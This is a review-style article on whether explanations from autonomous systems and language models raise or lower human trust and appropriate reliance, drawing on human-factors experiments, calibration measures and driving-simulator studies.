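# Do explanations of an autonomous system's actions raise or lower trust, and when do longer ones hurt?

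## What does it mean for trust in a system to be well calibrated?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions, such as a robot, a self-driving car, a drone or an AI agent. Many can give reasons for their actions. A delivery robot might report that it took a side street because roadworks had closed the main one, and a language model might produce several pages of working before it answers a physics question. Engineers often add such explanations to win people's trust, among other purposes. Researchers test whether explanations have that effect by giving some participants an explanation and others a shorter one or none, then comparing what the groups think and do.

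More trust is only sometimes a good result. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review from human-factors research (the study of how people work with machines), begins with failures caused by too much trust and by too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Raising trust would have helped in the mills but done harm on the ship.

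### Kinds of explanation

A full explanation lists every reason that the explaining method finds for an action. A contrastive explanation answers "why this instead of that?" by listing only the reasons that distinguish the action taken (the fact) from an alternative (the foil).

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, gives the example of a software agent, built from beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI), whose goal is to get coffee. It can get coffee from the office kitchen, which requires a staff card, from the pods in the office of a colleague, Ann, or from a shop. It fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. The full answer to "why did you fetch your own card?" has six parts, including that Ann is out and that kitchen coffee ranks above shop coffee. The answer to "why your own card instead of a colleague's?" has two parts: the agent's own card was available,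 and using it ranks above borrowing one. An experiment that compares these two kinds of explanation therefore changes both content and length, so it is hard to tell which one caused any effect.

Language models can produce several kinds of explanation. A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. A reasoning summary is a shortened version of the trace, shown to the user instead. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all show something like this and withhold the raw trace. A model can also justify its answer afterwards, either by arguing only for it or by giving a two-sided explanation, with arguments for and against. Nothing guarantees that a trace matches the computation behind the answer. In *Explaining Too Much?* (2026), Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues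 set that problem aside and treat the trace as a part of the interface that may or may not help the reader. That seems the right approach for experiments on trust, since an unfaithful explanation can influence a reader just as a faithful one can.

### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behavior that follows. *How Can I Trust You?* describes reliance on a car that can steer and brake for itself as leaving the automation on and monitoring the driving less. Relying on an AI adviser usually means accepting its answer.

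In Lee and See's account, trust influences whether people rely on a system but does not determine it. People's beliefs about a system shape their trust, trust shapes their intention to rely on the system, and they act on that intention only if circumstances allow. A driver may trust the automation fully but have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

Researchers mostly measure trust with questionnaires. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) used a short one, in which participants rated three statements from 1 to 7 ("I could trust the AI tool", "I was confident in the AI tool", "The AI tool was reliable"). Winikoff's participants read scenarios about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. They rated their agreement with "I trust the autonomous system" after every scenario and filled in a longer questionnaire after every third. Ratings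 of trust are noisy even within one person and one sitting. Of the 131 people who had passed the attention checks, Winikoff dropped 27 because their scores on the two measures, rescaled to ten points, differed by two points or more.

Researchers measure reliance by counting decisions. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* reports how often screeners stopped a bag when a diagnostic aid signalled a prohibited item and, separately, how often they passed a bag when the aid signalled none. The study also gave participants a 12-item trust questionnaire, so it measured both reliance and self-reported trust.

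Studies disagree about how closely people's trust in a system matches their reliance on it. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. When experimenters made the automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence, the review's term for reliance. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, by contrast, participants depended on the automation more as it improved and less as it got worse, while their trust ratings did not change. In *Humans vs. Robots* (2026), trust scores were unrelated to how much people used a robot's pointing gestures. The link looks stronger in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), where people's self-reported reliance on an AI system correlated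 at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice. But that correlation leaves more than four-fifths of the variation unexplained, and the study also reports negative correlations within its separate explanation conditions, so the overall figure needs caution.

Self-confidence probably explains part of the gap between trust and reliance. The review *Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes a paired scale based on the prediction that operators hand over a task when their trust in the system exceeds their confidence in doing the task alone. Someone can therefore come to trust a machine much more and still sensibly do the task by hand, if their self-confidence remains higher.

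Lee and See wrote about appropriate reliance, which avoids both misuse (relying on automation where it fails) and disuse (rejecting automation that works). Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, apply the distinction to AI advice, which people rely on appropriately when they accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. They review 22 experiments and conclude that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people are doing this. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, are similarly cautious in a study of 489,283 exchanges with chatbots. They label many of the users' next messages as accepting, checking or challenging the answer, but they do not infer users' private trust from any of these acts.

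Simple acceptance rates have a related weakness, since they don't account for whether the advice was right. Eight of the 22 studies report an agreement fraction, the share of decisions on which the user agrees with the system, and eight report a switch fraction, the share on which the user changes an initial decision after seeing the advice. A better method is to measure responses to correct and incorrect advice separately. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that natural-language explanations raised acceptance of correct AI advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, with no measurable fall in how often participants overrode incorrect advice. The paper still warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. A slight increase in people's general tendency to agree could produce similar results.

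Agreement can also be coincidence. A user who would have given the same answer unaided has not relied on anything, and for this reason 20 of the 22 studies ask for a first decision before they show the advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, write the requirement into their definition. Reliance, for them, is the probability that the final decision $a$ follows the AI's recommendation $y^{AI}$, given that this differs from the person's own recommendation $y^{H}$:

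$$\gamma = \Pr\left[a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}\right]$$

### Understanding, and belief that an action was correct

Experiments on explanations often collect two further judgements that are easy to mistake for trust. One is perceived understanding, which is how well people think they understand the system. Winikoff measured it with a single five-point item. A participant can score high on such an item without being able to predict anything the system will do.

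Some studies instead measure belief that a particular action or answer was correct. Trust is an attitude to the system as a whole, so a person may trust a drone in general but think it took the wrong route this time. Winikoff asked, "Do you believe that the system did what it should in this case?" and allowed yes, no or unsure. Palod and colleagues asked participants to judge each AI answer correct or incorrect and then rate their confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked participants for the probability that a language model's answer was right. They also varied the length of the model's explanations.

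The probability estimate is the most useful of these because it can be checked. An experimenter can count how often forecasts given a probability of 0.8 come true, but has nothing to compare with a trust score of 5 out of 7. Studies differ in what participants forecast. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments rated the model's answer, while the main confidence question in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment was about the participant's own answer after consulting the model. A person can judge one of these accurately and still be quite wrong about the other.

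### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely confidence matches the actual success rate. Lee and See apply the term to trust in general. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the system can do, and distrust (or undertrust) is trust that falls short of it. When trust is expressed as a probability, a person is well calibrated if about 80% of the actions they rate as 0.8 likely to be right turn out to be right, and likewise for every other rating.

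Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct actions from incorrect ones, whatever the overall level of confidence. Lee and See describe a similar concept called resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in the system's capability produces only a small change in trust.

Expected calibration error measures the first property. The analyst sorts all $N$ ratings into $M$ bins of equal width, finds in each bin $B_m$ the gap between the average confidence and the share of actions that were right, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

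$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\right|$$

An error of zero means perfect calibration. Because the formula uses absolute gaps, it does not show whether people were overconfident or underconfident, so researchers often also report the signed difference between mean confidence and accuracy. The bins also need plenty of data. Steyvers and colleagues had 40 questions per participant, so they had to pool participants and compute the error for whole groups. In a pooled figure, one person's overconfidence can cancel another's underconfidence.

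For discrimination the usual measure is the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve in question plots hits against false alarms, but there is an easier way to think of the area. Take every possible pair of one correct and one incorrect action. The area is the share of pairs in which the correct action got the higher rating, with a tie counting as half:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{N_{+}N_{-}}\sum_{i=1}^{N_{+}}\sum_{j=1}^{N_{-}}\left[I(C_i > C_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}I(C_i = C_j)\right]$$

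Here $N_{+}$ and $N_{-}$ are the numbers of correct and incorrect actions, $C_i$ and $C_j$ are their ratings, and $I$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The measure requires some failures, so Fernandes and colleagues had to exclude from this calculation one participant who answered all ten questions correctly.

The Brier score takes in both properties at once. It is the mean squared error of the stated confidence $c_i$, where the outcome $y_i$ is 1 for a correct action and 0 for an incorrect one:

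$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. Someone who answers 0.5 every time scores exactly 0.25 whatever the outcomes, so a score above 0.25 is worse than always answering 0.5.

### One hundred actions

Suppose a system acts 100 times. The user gives a confidence of 0.8 to 50 of the actions, and 40 of those are right. The user gives 0.4 to the other 50, and 20 of those are right. Each rating matches the fraction of actions that were right, so the calibration error is 0.

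For the Brier score, the 40 correct actions rated 0.8 contribute 0.04 each and the 10 incorrect ones contribute 0.64 each, for a total of 8. In the other group, the 20 correct actions contribute 0.36 each and the 30 incorrect ones contribute 0.16 each, for a total of 12. The sum is 20 over 100 actions, so the score is 0.20.

Pairing each of the 60 correct actions with each of the 40 incorrect ones gives 2,400 pairs. The correct action has the higher rating in 1,200 of them (40 times 30) and ties in 1,000. Counting each tie as half, the area is 1,700 divided by 2,400, or about 0.71. How ties are counted matters a great deal when people use only a few ratings. The formula that Steyvers and colleagues print gives no credit for ties and would yield 0.50 on the same data, which would look like pure chance.

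Suppose something, perhaps a longer explanation, adds 0.15 to every rating. The user trusts the system more but is no better informed. The area stays the same because the order of the ratings has not changed. The calibration error is now 0.15, and the Brier score rises by the square of that, 0.0225, to 0.2225. Subtracting 0.15 from every original rating would raise the Brier score by the same amount. For comparison, the table adds two more users, both watching a system that is right 60 times in 100.

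| Ratings | Mean rating | Calibration error | Brier score | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 on 50 actions (40 right), 0.4 on 50 (20 right) | 0.60 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| The same, with 0.15 added to each | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.2225 | 0.71 |
| The same, with 0.15 taken from each | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.2225 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 on every action | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 on 60 actions (54 right), 0.15 on 40 (6 right) | 0.60 | 0 | 0.105 | 0.88 |

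A rise in trust is therefore not evidence that the user's judgement improved. A rise of 0.15 corrects the mean trust of a user who began at 0.45, but makes it too high for one who began at 0.60. Mean trust can also stay the same while judgement gets much better or worse, as the three rows with a mean of 0.60 show. A user who says 0.6 every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't know which actions to stop.

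How a shift in confidence affects reliance depends on the user's threshold for accepting an action. Suppose the user accepts every action rated 0.5 or higher. With the original ratings, the user accepts 50 actions, 10 of them wrong. If every rating rises by 0.15, the user accepts all the actions, including the 40 wrong ones. This doubles what Palod and colleagues call false trust, the share of accepted answers that are incorrect, from 20% to 40%. Lowering the ratings by 0.15 instead changes none of the user's decisions. With a threshold of 0.7, raising the ratings has no effect, but lowering them leads the user to reject everything, including 60 actions that were right. The two shifts worsen the Brier score equally, but a person supervising a drone would not consider them equally bad. False trust is also an incomplete measure, since a user who rejects nearly everything can score very well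 on it.

The 10 wrong actions that the original user accepts would count as over-reliance on the usual definition. But the user had no way to tell them from the 40 right ones with the same rating, and accepting all 50 was a reasonable decision. Guo and colleagues object to the usual definition partly because it doesn't separate mistakes like these from relying on the AI too much. They compare each participant with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI equally often, but always in the cases where following it helps most. Discrimination loss is how much worse the participant does than this ideal. Reliance loss is the loss that remains even for the ideal, because it follows the AI too often or too seldom. Someone who always follows the AI has no discrimination loss, only reliance loss, so either figure can mislead on its own.

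## Does giving any explanation at all raise trust?

An explanation might raise trust because of what people learn from it, or simply because they were given one. The best-known evidence for the second possibility is an experiment in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use the copier in a university library and asked to go first.

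Some people heard only the request. A second group also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush"), and a third heard an empty one ("because I have to make copies"), which is true of everyone who uses a copier. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more. The table gives the share of people who agreed.

| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
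|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% of 15 | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large favour | 24% of 25 | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

For a small favour, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. Langer and colleagues think people were following a script of agreeing to any request that came with a reason, without taking in what the reason was. For a large favour, the empty reason worked no better than giving none, and the advantage of the real one fell just short of statistical significance.

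The famous small-favour result is weak evidence because it rests on 14 people out of 15 agreeing instead of 9, and one of the two experimenters knew the hypothesis. A statistics blog post, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), counted 1,514 citations of the study, some quite uncritical, and pointed to a partial replication by Folkes, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984). In the replication, compliance depended on the kind of reason the experimenter gave, so people must have paid some attention to the content.

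### Empty explanations from software

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same idea on a diet app. Thirty people, all with a background in IT, used a mock-up of the app to plan meals for a fictional mother who wanted to lose weight. Ten got no explanations, ten got empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm," and ten got real ones, which described how the app calculated calorie needs and the certainty of each recommendation.

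Only 2 of the 10 people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations. With empty explanations, 9 of 10 agreed, and with real ones, all 10 did. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad the app recommended for lunch, but four people did in each of the other groups.

Eiband and colleagues reported these results without significance tests because the groups were so small. A split of 0 to 4 between two groups of ten would come up by chance about 9% of the time. The wording is also a problem, because one of the "empty" explanations told people that they would get the best result from the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it. That reason is empty, but the explanation still promised the best result, which people who chose salad said they wanted for the mother. Still, the paper seems right to advise other experimenters to compare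 a real explanation with an empty one as well as with none, because otherwise they cannot tell whether the content had any effect.

Poor explanations can also backfire. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, with help from an AI. Participants who saw "bogus" explanations, which sounded plausible but did not reflect how the AI worked, were less likely to follow it than those who saw no explanation. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans. One possible difference is that people could disagree with these explanations more easily than with the statement that an algorithm needs your details.

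### More acceptance of right and wrong advice

By 2020 a number of experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI adviser explained its answers. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these experiments was usually much more accurate than the people it advised. In one experiment, people sorting genuine hotel reviews from fake ones were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help. The AI alone was right 87.0% of the time, so people would have scored higher by leaving the whole job to it. When an adviser is that much better than the user, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their scores, even if they have understood nothing.

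Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as good as people. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the law school admission test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions, and people working alone in pilot studies came within three percentage points of the AI's accuracy. The researchers recruited 1,626 people, and about 100 remained in each condition after screening. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which highlighted the most influential words in a review or gave a short argument for an LSAT answer. For the reviews, an extra bonus started at 90% accuracy, so nobody could earn it just by copying the AI.

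On all three tasks, people with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not measurably improve their accuracy. For beer reviews, accuracy was 89% when people saw the AI's confidence score and 88% when they also saw an explanation of its answer. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right, so losses when it was wrong offset the gains when it was right. This result makes it hard to treat higher acceptance as evidence that an explanation helped.

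With book reviews, however, when the AI was wrong, people who saw its explanation did 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews. Participants learned the right answer after every review, so a few obvious mistakes may have taught them to be careful. The researchers also tried highlighting the words that favoured the opposite answer. In the pilot study, this made people less likely to accept wrong advice, but it did not raise overall accuracy.

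### Explanations, sources and contradictions from a language model

The explanations in those review tasks were mostly highlighted words. Language models usually explain their answers in fluent prose without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) began by watching 16 people think aloud as they each used ChatGPT to answer a general factual question, a question about health or law, and a maths problem.

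ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of the 48 cases, and participants agreed with it in 33 of them. It was wrong in 13 cases, and participants agreed in 9. It gave no answer in the remaining case. Participants' average confidence was slightly higher when they agreed with a wrong answer (6.15 out of 7) than when they agreed with a right one (5.97). Everyone then tried again with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain step by step or telling it that it was wrong. Only 3 of 47 answers changed, all for the better, but confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

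Three features of ChatGPT's responses seemed to influence people: explanations, contradictions and sources. One participant said that the more explanation ChatGPT gave, the more they could rely on the answer. Contradictions made people suspicious, as when ChatGPT generated the claims that Paris had hosted more Summer Olympics than Tokyo and that each had hosted two. Sources let people check the answers. In 7 of the 11 cases where someone got the right answer although ChatGPT had it wrong, they had looked at sources.

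To test these features, Kim and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with 308 participants. Each participant answered eight two-choice trivia questions, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water, with help from a fictional language model named Theta. Theta was right on four questions and wrong on four. In each set of four, it gave one answer alone, one with an explanation, one with three clickable sources and one with both. Participants got no feedback and did not know that Theta was wrong half the time. The last column of the table shows participants' average accuracy across the questions Theta got right and those it got wrong.

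| Shown with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

An explanation on its own raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by 4.6 points. It also raised participants' ratings of how well Theta had justified its answer, from 2.6 to 5.5 out of 7 for right answers and from 2.8 to 5.5 for wrong ones, so the justifications of wrong answers were just as convincing. Confidence also rose in both cases. When Theta was right and gave no sources, 71% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question if there was no explanation, compared with 28% if there was one.

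Sources had a different effect. On their own, they raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, reversing most of that drop.

The accuracy figures are low, given that guessing would score 50%, because the researchers deliberately picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. The wrong answers therefore looked more plausible than the right ones, and people who saw only Theta's answer agreed with it more often when it was wrong. So the comparisons between rows are more informative than the absolute levels.

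It is unclear how the sources helped, since 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time and people who had sources but did not click 24.2%, compared with 19.5% when there were no sources. Those who clicked may have been more careful people, so reading the sources may not explain all of the difference. Kim and colleagues also checked that the sources were real and relevant, and found them mostly accurate, which chatbot users cannot take for granted.

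The evidence on contradictions is weaker, since Kim and colleagues did not create them on purpose. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those that came with a consistent one. The lower figure comes from only three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways. Participants agreed with about 73% of wrong answers that had no explanation, averaged over the cases with and without sources, so a contradiction seems to have roughly cancelled the extra agreement that an explanation brings.

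### Studies with small or mixed effects

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found that explanations had almost no effect on whether people relied on an AI. The 208 participants acted as fact-checkers. For each of eight claims, they saw the AI's verdict (true or false) and its certainty as a percentage, then chose either to use the verdict or to do more research. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain, and a third read only a sentence restating the verdict and the certainty. On the same screen, everyone could open the two documents the AI had used.

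| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Confidence in own decision (1 to 7) | 5.70 | 5.78 | 5.78 |
| Trust in the AI (10 to 50) | 33.9 | 33.4 | 32.0 |

None of these differences between groups was significant. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints the paper verbatim, so the two count as one experiment. People who read explanations of the verdict used right verdicts about 3 points more often than people with no explanation, and wrong ones about 4 points more often. These differences could easily be due to chance, but they could also reflect a weaker version of the effect Kim and colleagues found. Warren and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a medium effect, so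 they could have missed a small one.

Explanations made people less likely to open all the documents. Without explanations, 83% of participants opened them all, compared with 57% of those who read explanations of the verdict and 55% of those who read explanations of the uncertainty. Some people evidently treated the explanation as a substitute for the evidence, but they did not accept a significantly greater share of wrong verdicts in this experiment.

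*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), by the team that ran the Eurovision experiment, reports more mixed results. Participants predicted from students' records whether each student would graduate or drop out. They made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. The analysis covers 283 people, who made 15 predictions each. Some saw no explanation. The others were shown which facts about the student had most influenced the AI's suggestion, through highlighting in the data table, a bar chart or a written text.

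When the AI disagreed with a participant's first choice, the participant switched to its answer 48% of the time if the AI was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. These figures pool all four groups, including the one with no explanation, so they do not show what explanations added. Participants went from 65.5% correct on their first choices to 72.3% on their final ones, about what they would have scored by copying the AI, which was right 73% of the time.

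Prior experience with AI made a large difference to how people responded to the text.

| Switched to the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 48% | 34% |
| No AI experience, all conditions | 51.0% | 40.2% |
| AI experience, all conditions | 47.1% | 32.3% |
| No AI experience, text explanation | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| AI experience, text explanation | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| AI experience, bar chart | 53.0% | 59.0% |

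People without AI experience who read a text switched about three quarters of the time, almost regardless of whether the AI was right. Experienced people were better at telling whether the AI was right when they read the text, but with the bar chart they switched more often when the AI was wrong. Highlighting had no clear effect on switching. In a statistical model, the odds of switching were 6.5 times as high with a text as with no explanation, and 4.9 times as high with a bar chart. Both estimates are very imprecise, and the 95% interval for the text is about 2 to 22.

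Those comparisons are also weak because Spillner and colleagues tested the text and the bar chart in a second round, with a different AI model and an extra attention check that removed some participants. People who saw a text therefore differed from people who saw no explanation in more than the explanation. The researchers also describe the whole analysis as exploratory, and they turned to it after finding that participants were hardly reading. In the second round, 87% of participants missed an instruction hidden in one explanation to test their attention. In that trial the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so people had little reason to read on. Across the study, participants spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them.

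Averaged over many studies, the link between explanation and trust is positive but weak. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies from 2017 to 2024, mostly of systems other than generative AI. The average correlation between a system's explainability and people's trust in it was 0.196 (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218), which accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. Results varied between studies much more than chance would produce ($I^2$, the share of the variation that reflects real differences between studies, was 78%). Based on the paper's estimate of that spread, the true correlation in a new study could be anywhere from about zero to a little under 0.4.

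This average is a correlation, so it does not measure the effect of adding an explanation. It could be positive because explanations raise trust, or because people who already trust a system find it easier to understand. Thirty of the 90 studies relied on interviews and observation, which makes the pooled correlation even harder to interpret. Atf and Lewis also did not examine whether the extra trust was deserved.

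### Why the results differ

The control groups in these experiments saw very different things. Kim and colleagues compared an explanation with a bare one-sentence answer, which is unusual for a chatbot. In their comments, 28 participants wrote that they had gone against the chatbot, Theta, when it gave no explanation, and one found such answers "too hard to trust". Part of the measured effect may therefore be a penalty for leaving out something people expect. Bansal and colleagues' control group saw a confidence score. Warren and colleagues' control group read the verdict, the certainty and a sentence that repeated both, which is close to the empty explanation that Eiband and colleagues recommend as a baseline. That comparison found little difference, as we would expect if the mere presence of an explanation accounts for most of the effect.

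People could also check the AI's answers much more easily in some tasks than in others. Participants in the trivia experiment had almost no knowledge of their own to check a fluent paragraph against, and when sources were available, they opened them only about a quarter of the time. In the fact-checking experiment, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. Ease of checking is probably the most important difference, though no experiment here varied it alone. It also fits the photocopier study, in which an empty reason worked only when agreeing took little effort. Drivers and drone operators usually have much less chance to check, because they have to supervise a machine while they read.

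The measures also differ. Kim and colleagues' participants had to pick one of two answers, whereas Warren and colleagues' participants could always choose to do more research without penalty, so they could avoid relying on the AI when unsure. Questionnaires may measure something else. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people looked at charts meant to explain a model, with and without commentary written by a language model. The commentary raised trust ratings, and nearly all of the increase was statistically explained by people's sense that they understood (indirect effect 0.239; direct effect 0.016, indistinguishable from zero). The experimenters could not randomly assign perceived understanding, so the causal order is uncertain. But if the result is right, an explanation can raise trust scores by making people feel that they understand, whether or not they can judge the system's answers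 any better.

Whether extra agreement helps depends on how often the system is right. Theta was right half the time, and at that rate sources alone gave the best results. If Theta had been right 90% of the time, and participants had agreed with right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, their accuracy would have been about 63% with only the answer, 69% with sources, 72% with an explanation and 74% with both. An explanation alone overtakes sources alone once the system is right about three quarters of the time. The same explanations can therefore look helpful in an experiment with a very accurate system and harmful in one with an unreliable system, even though people are equally credulous in both.

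## Does more detail help drivers and drone operators?

Someone who supervises a moving vehicle has to take in an explanation while watching the road, a map or several camera feeds. Extra detail may help them catch a mistake, but it takes longer to absorb while the vehicle keeps moving. Researchers have mostly studied this trade-off in simulators, with mixed results, though the kind of detail seems to matter more than the amount.

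### A car that brakes by itself

In *Why did my car just do that?* (2014), Koo, Kwac and colleagues put 64 students in a simulator made from part of a Ford Mustang. The students steered and controlled their speed on a 12-kilometre course for about half an hour, but the car braked for them when debris or a pedestrian suddenly appeared in the road. One group heard how the car was acting ("Car is braking"), another heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), a third heard both ("Car is braking due to obstacle ahead") and a fourth heard no message.

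Drivers who heard only "Car is braking" went over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard the reason. Koo and colleagues do not report effect sizes, but the gap is very large, at about 1.3 standard deviations when calculated from their means and standard deviations. Drivers who heard only the reason did no better than drivers who heard nothing, although Koo and colleagues write in their abstract that the reason alone improved driving.

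The large gap may be partly luck. The messages made a significant difference to only one of six driving measures. The others included collisions, speeding and missed stop signs. If the messages had no effect, at least one of six independent measures would still show a result this strong about 6% of the time. It is also odd that a message about braking would affect steering. Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they became passive about the things it was not controlling, but the study did not measure whether drivers felt this way.

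The measure closest to trust was an index of how well the words "intelligent", "helpful", "dominant" and "reliable" described the car. Drivers who heard the reason, with or without the other message, gave the car an average of 24.3, compared with 21.4 from the rest, a difference of just under 0.6 standard deviations.

Koo and colleagues also report that drivers felt most anxious, annoyed and frustrated when they heard both messages, perhaps because they had too much to take in. But according to the paper, higher scores mean better feelings, and the group that supposedly felt worst scored higher (15.6) than the group that supposedly felt best (11.8). The claim is backwards unless the researchers left the scale unreversed, in which case higher scores mean worse feelings.

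Every alert the paper describes came with a real hazard, so the experiment cannot show whether either message would help a driver notice that the car had braked for no good reason.

### Before or after the car acts

The voice in that simulator announced the braking in advance. *Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) tested timing directly, with 32 people in a driving simulator at the University of Michigan. Explanations raised trust when they came before the self-driving car acted, but did little when they came afterwards.

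An explanation given before the action is also a warning, so part of the benefit may come from not being surprised. But Koo and colleagues report that the bare warning "Car is braking" did not improve people's opinion of the car, which suggests that giving the reason matters too.

### Passengers who hear about the car's mistakes

Passengers can understand a car better without trusting it more. In *Why Not Explain?*, Omeiza, Kollnig and colleagues studied 101 people who assessed driving events using different types of explanation. Explanations that named the cause of the car's action improved their task performance and understanding but did not directly raise trust.

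*Towards Accountability*, by Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, also reports a study of 101 people. The type of explanation mattered mostly in emergencies and collisions, and the researchers conclude that explanations that name causes, especially contrastive ones, can improve accountability. They mean that developers and regulators could assess the vehicle's behaviour more easily, not that participants assigned blame more accurately. The two papers probably report the same experiment, because Omeiza's 2022 thesis on the same research, *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, describes only one study with 101 participants.

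The thesis also includes a later experiment on the amount of detail, reported separately in *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024). Thirty-nine people in virtual-reality headsets rode as passengers in a simulated self-driving car that explained its actions aloud. On one ride the explanations were vague enough to hide any mistakes in what the car had recognised. On the other two they were specific, such as "Stopping because cyclist stopped on my lane", and revealed a few mistakes on one ride and many on the other.

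Passengers felt less safe and more anxious when specific explanations revealed many mistakes than when they revealed few. They also felt more inclined to take control than with vague explanations. It is less clear whether specific explanations made passengers feel safer when there were few mistakes. According to the paper's abstract, they did, but according to its introduction, specificity had no significant effect on perceived safety.

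It's hard to judge whether this extra anxiety is justified. A car that mistakes a van for a bus may still drive well, so the explanation may worry the passenger for nothing. But if the same car might also mistake a cyclist for something harmless, some worry is reasonable. The passenger can't tell from one spoken sentence whether the mistake matters. The researchers point out that the information is more useful to a remote operator who can take over.

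### What an agent is doing, why, and what it expects

Military researchers often sort the information a system gives its operator into three levels of transparency, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. Level 1 covers what the system is trying to do, level 2 covers why, and level 3 covers what it expects to happen, including how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain it is. The levels match three stages of situation awareness, in which the operator notices what is going on, understands it and predicts what comes next.

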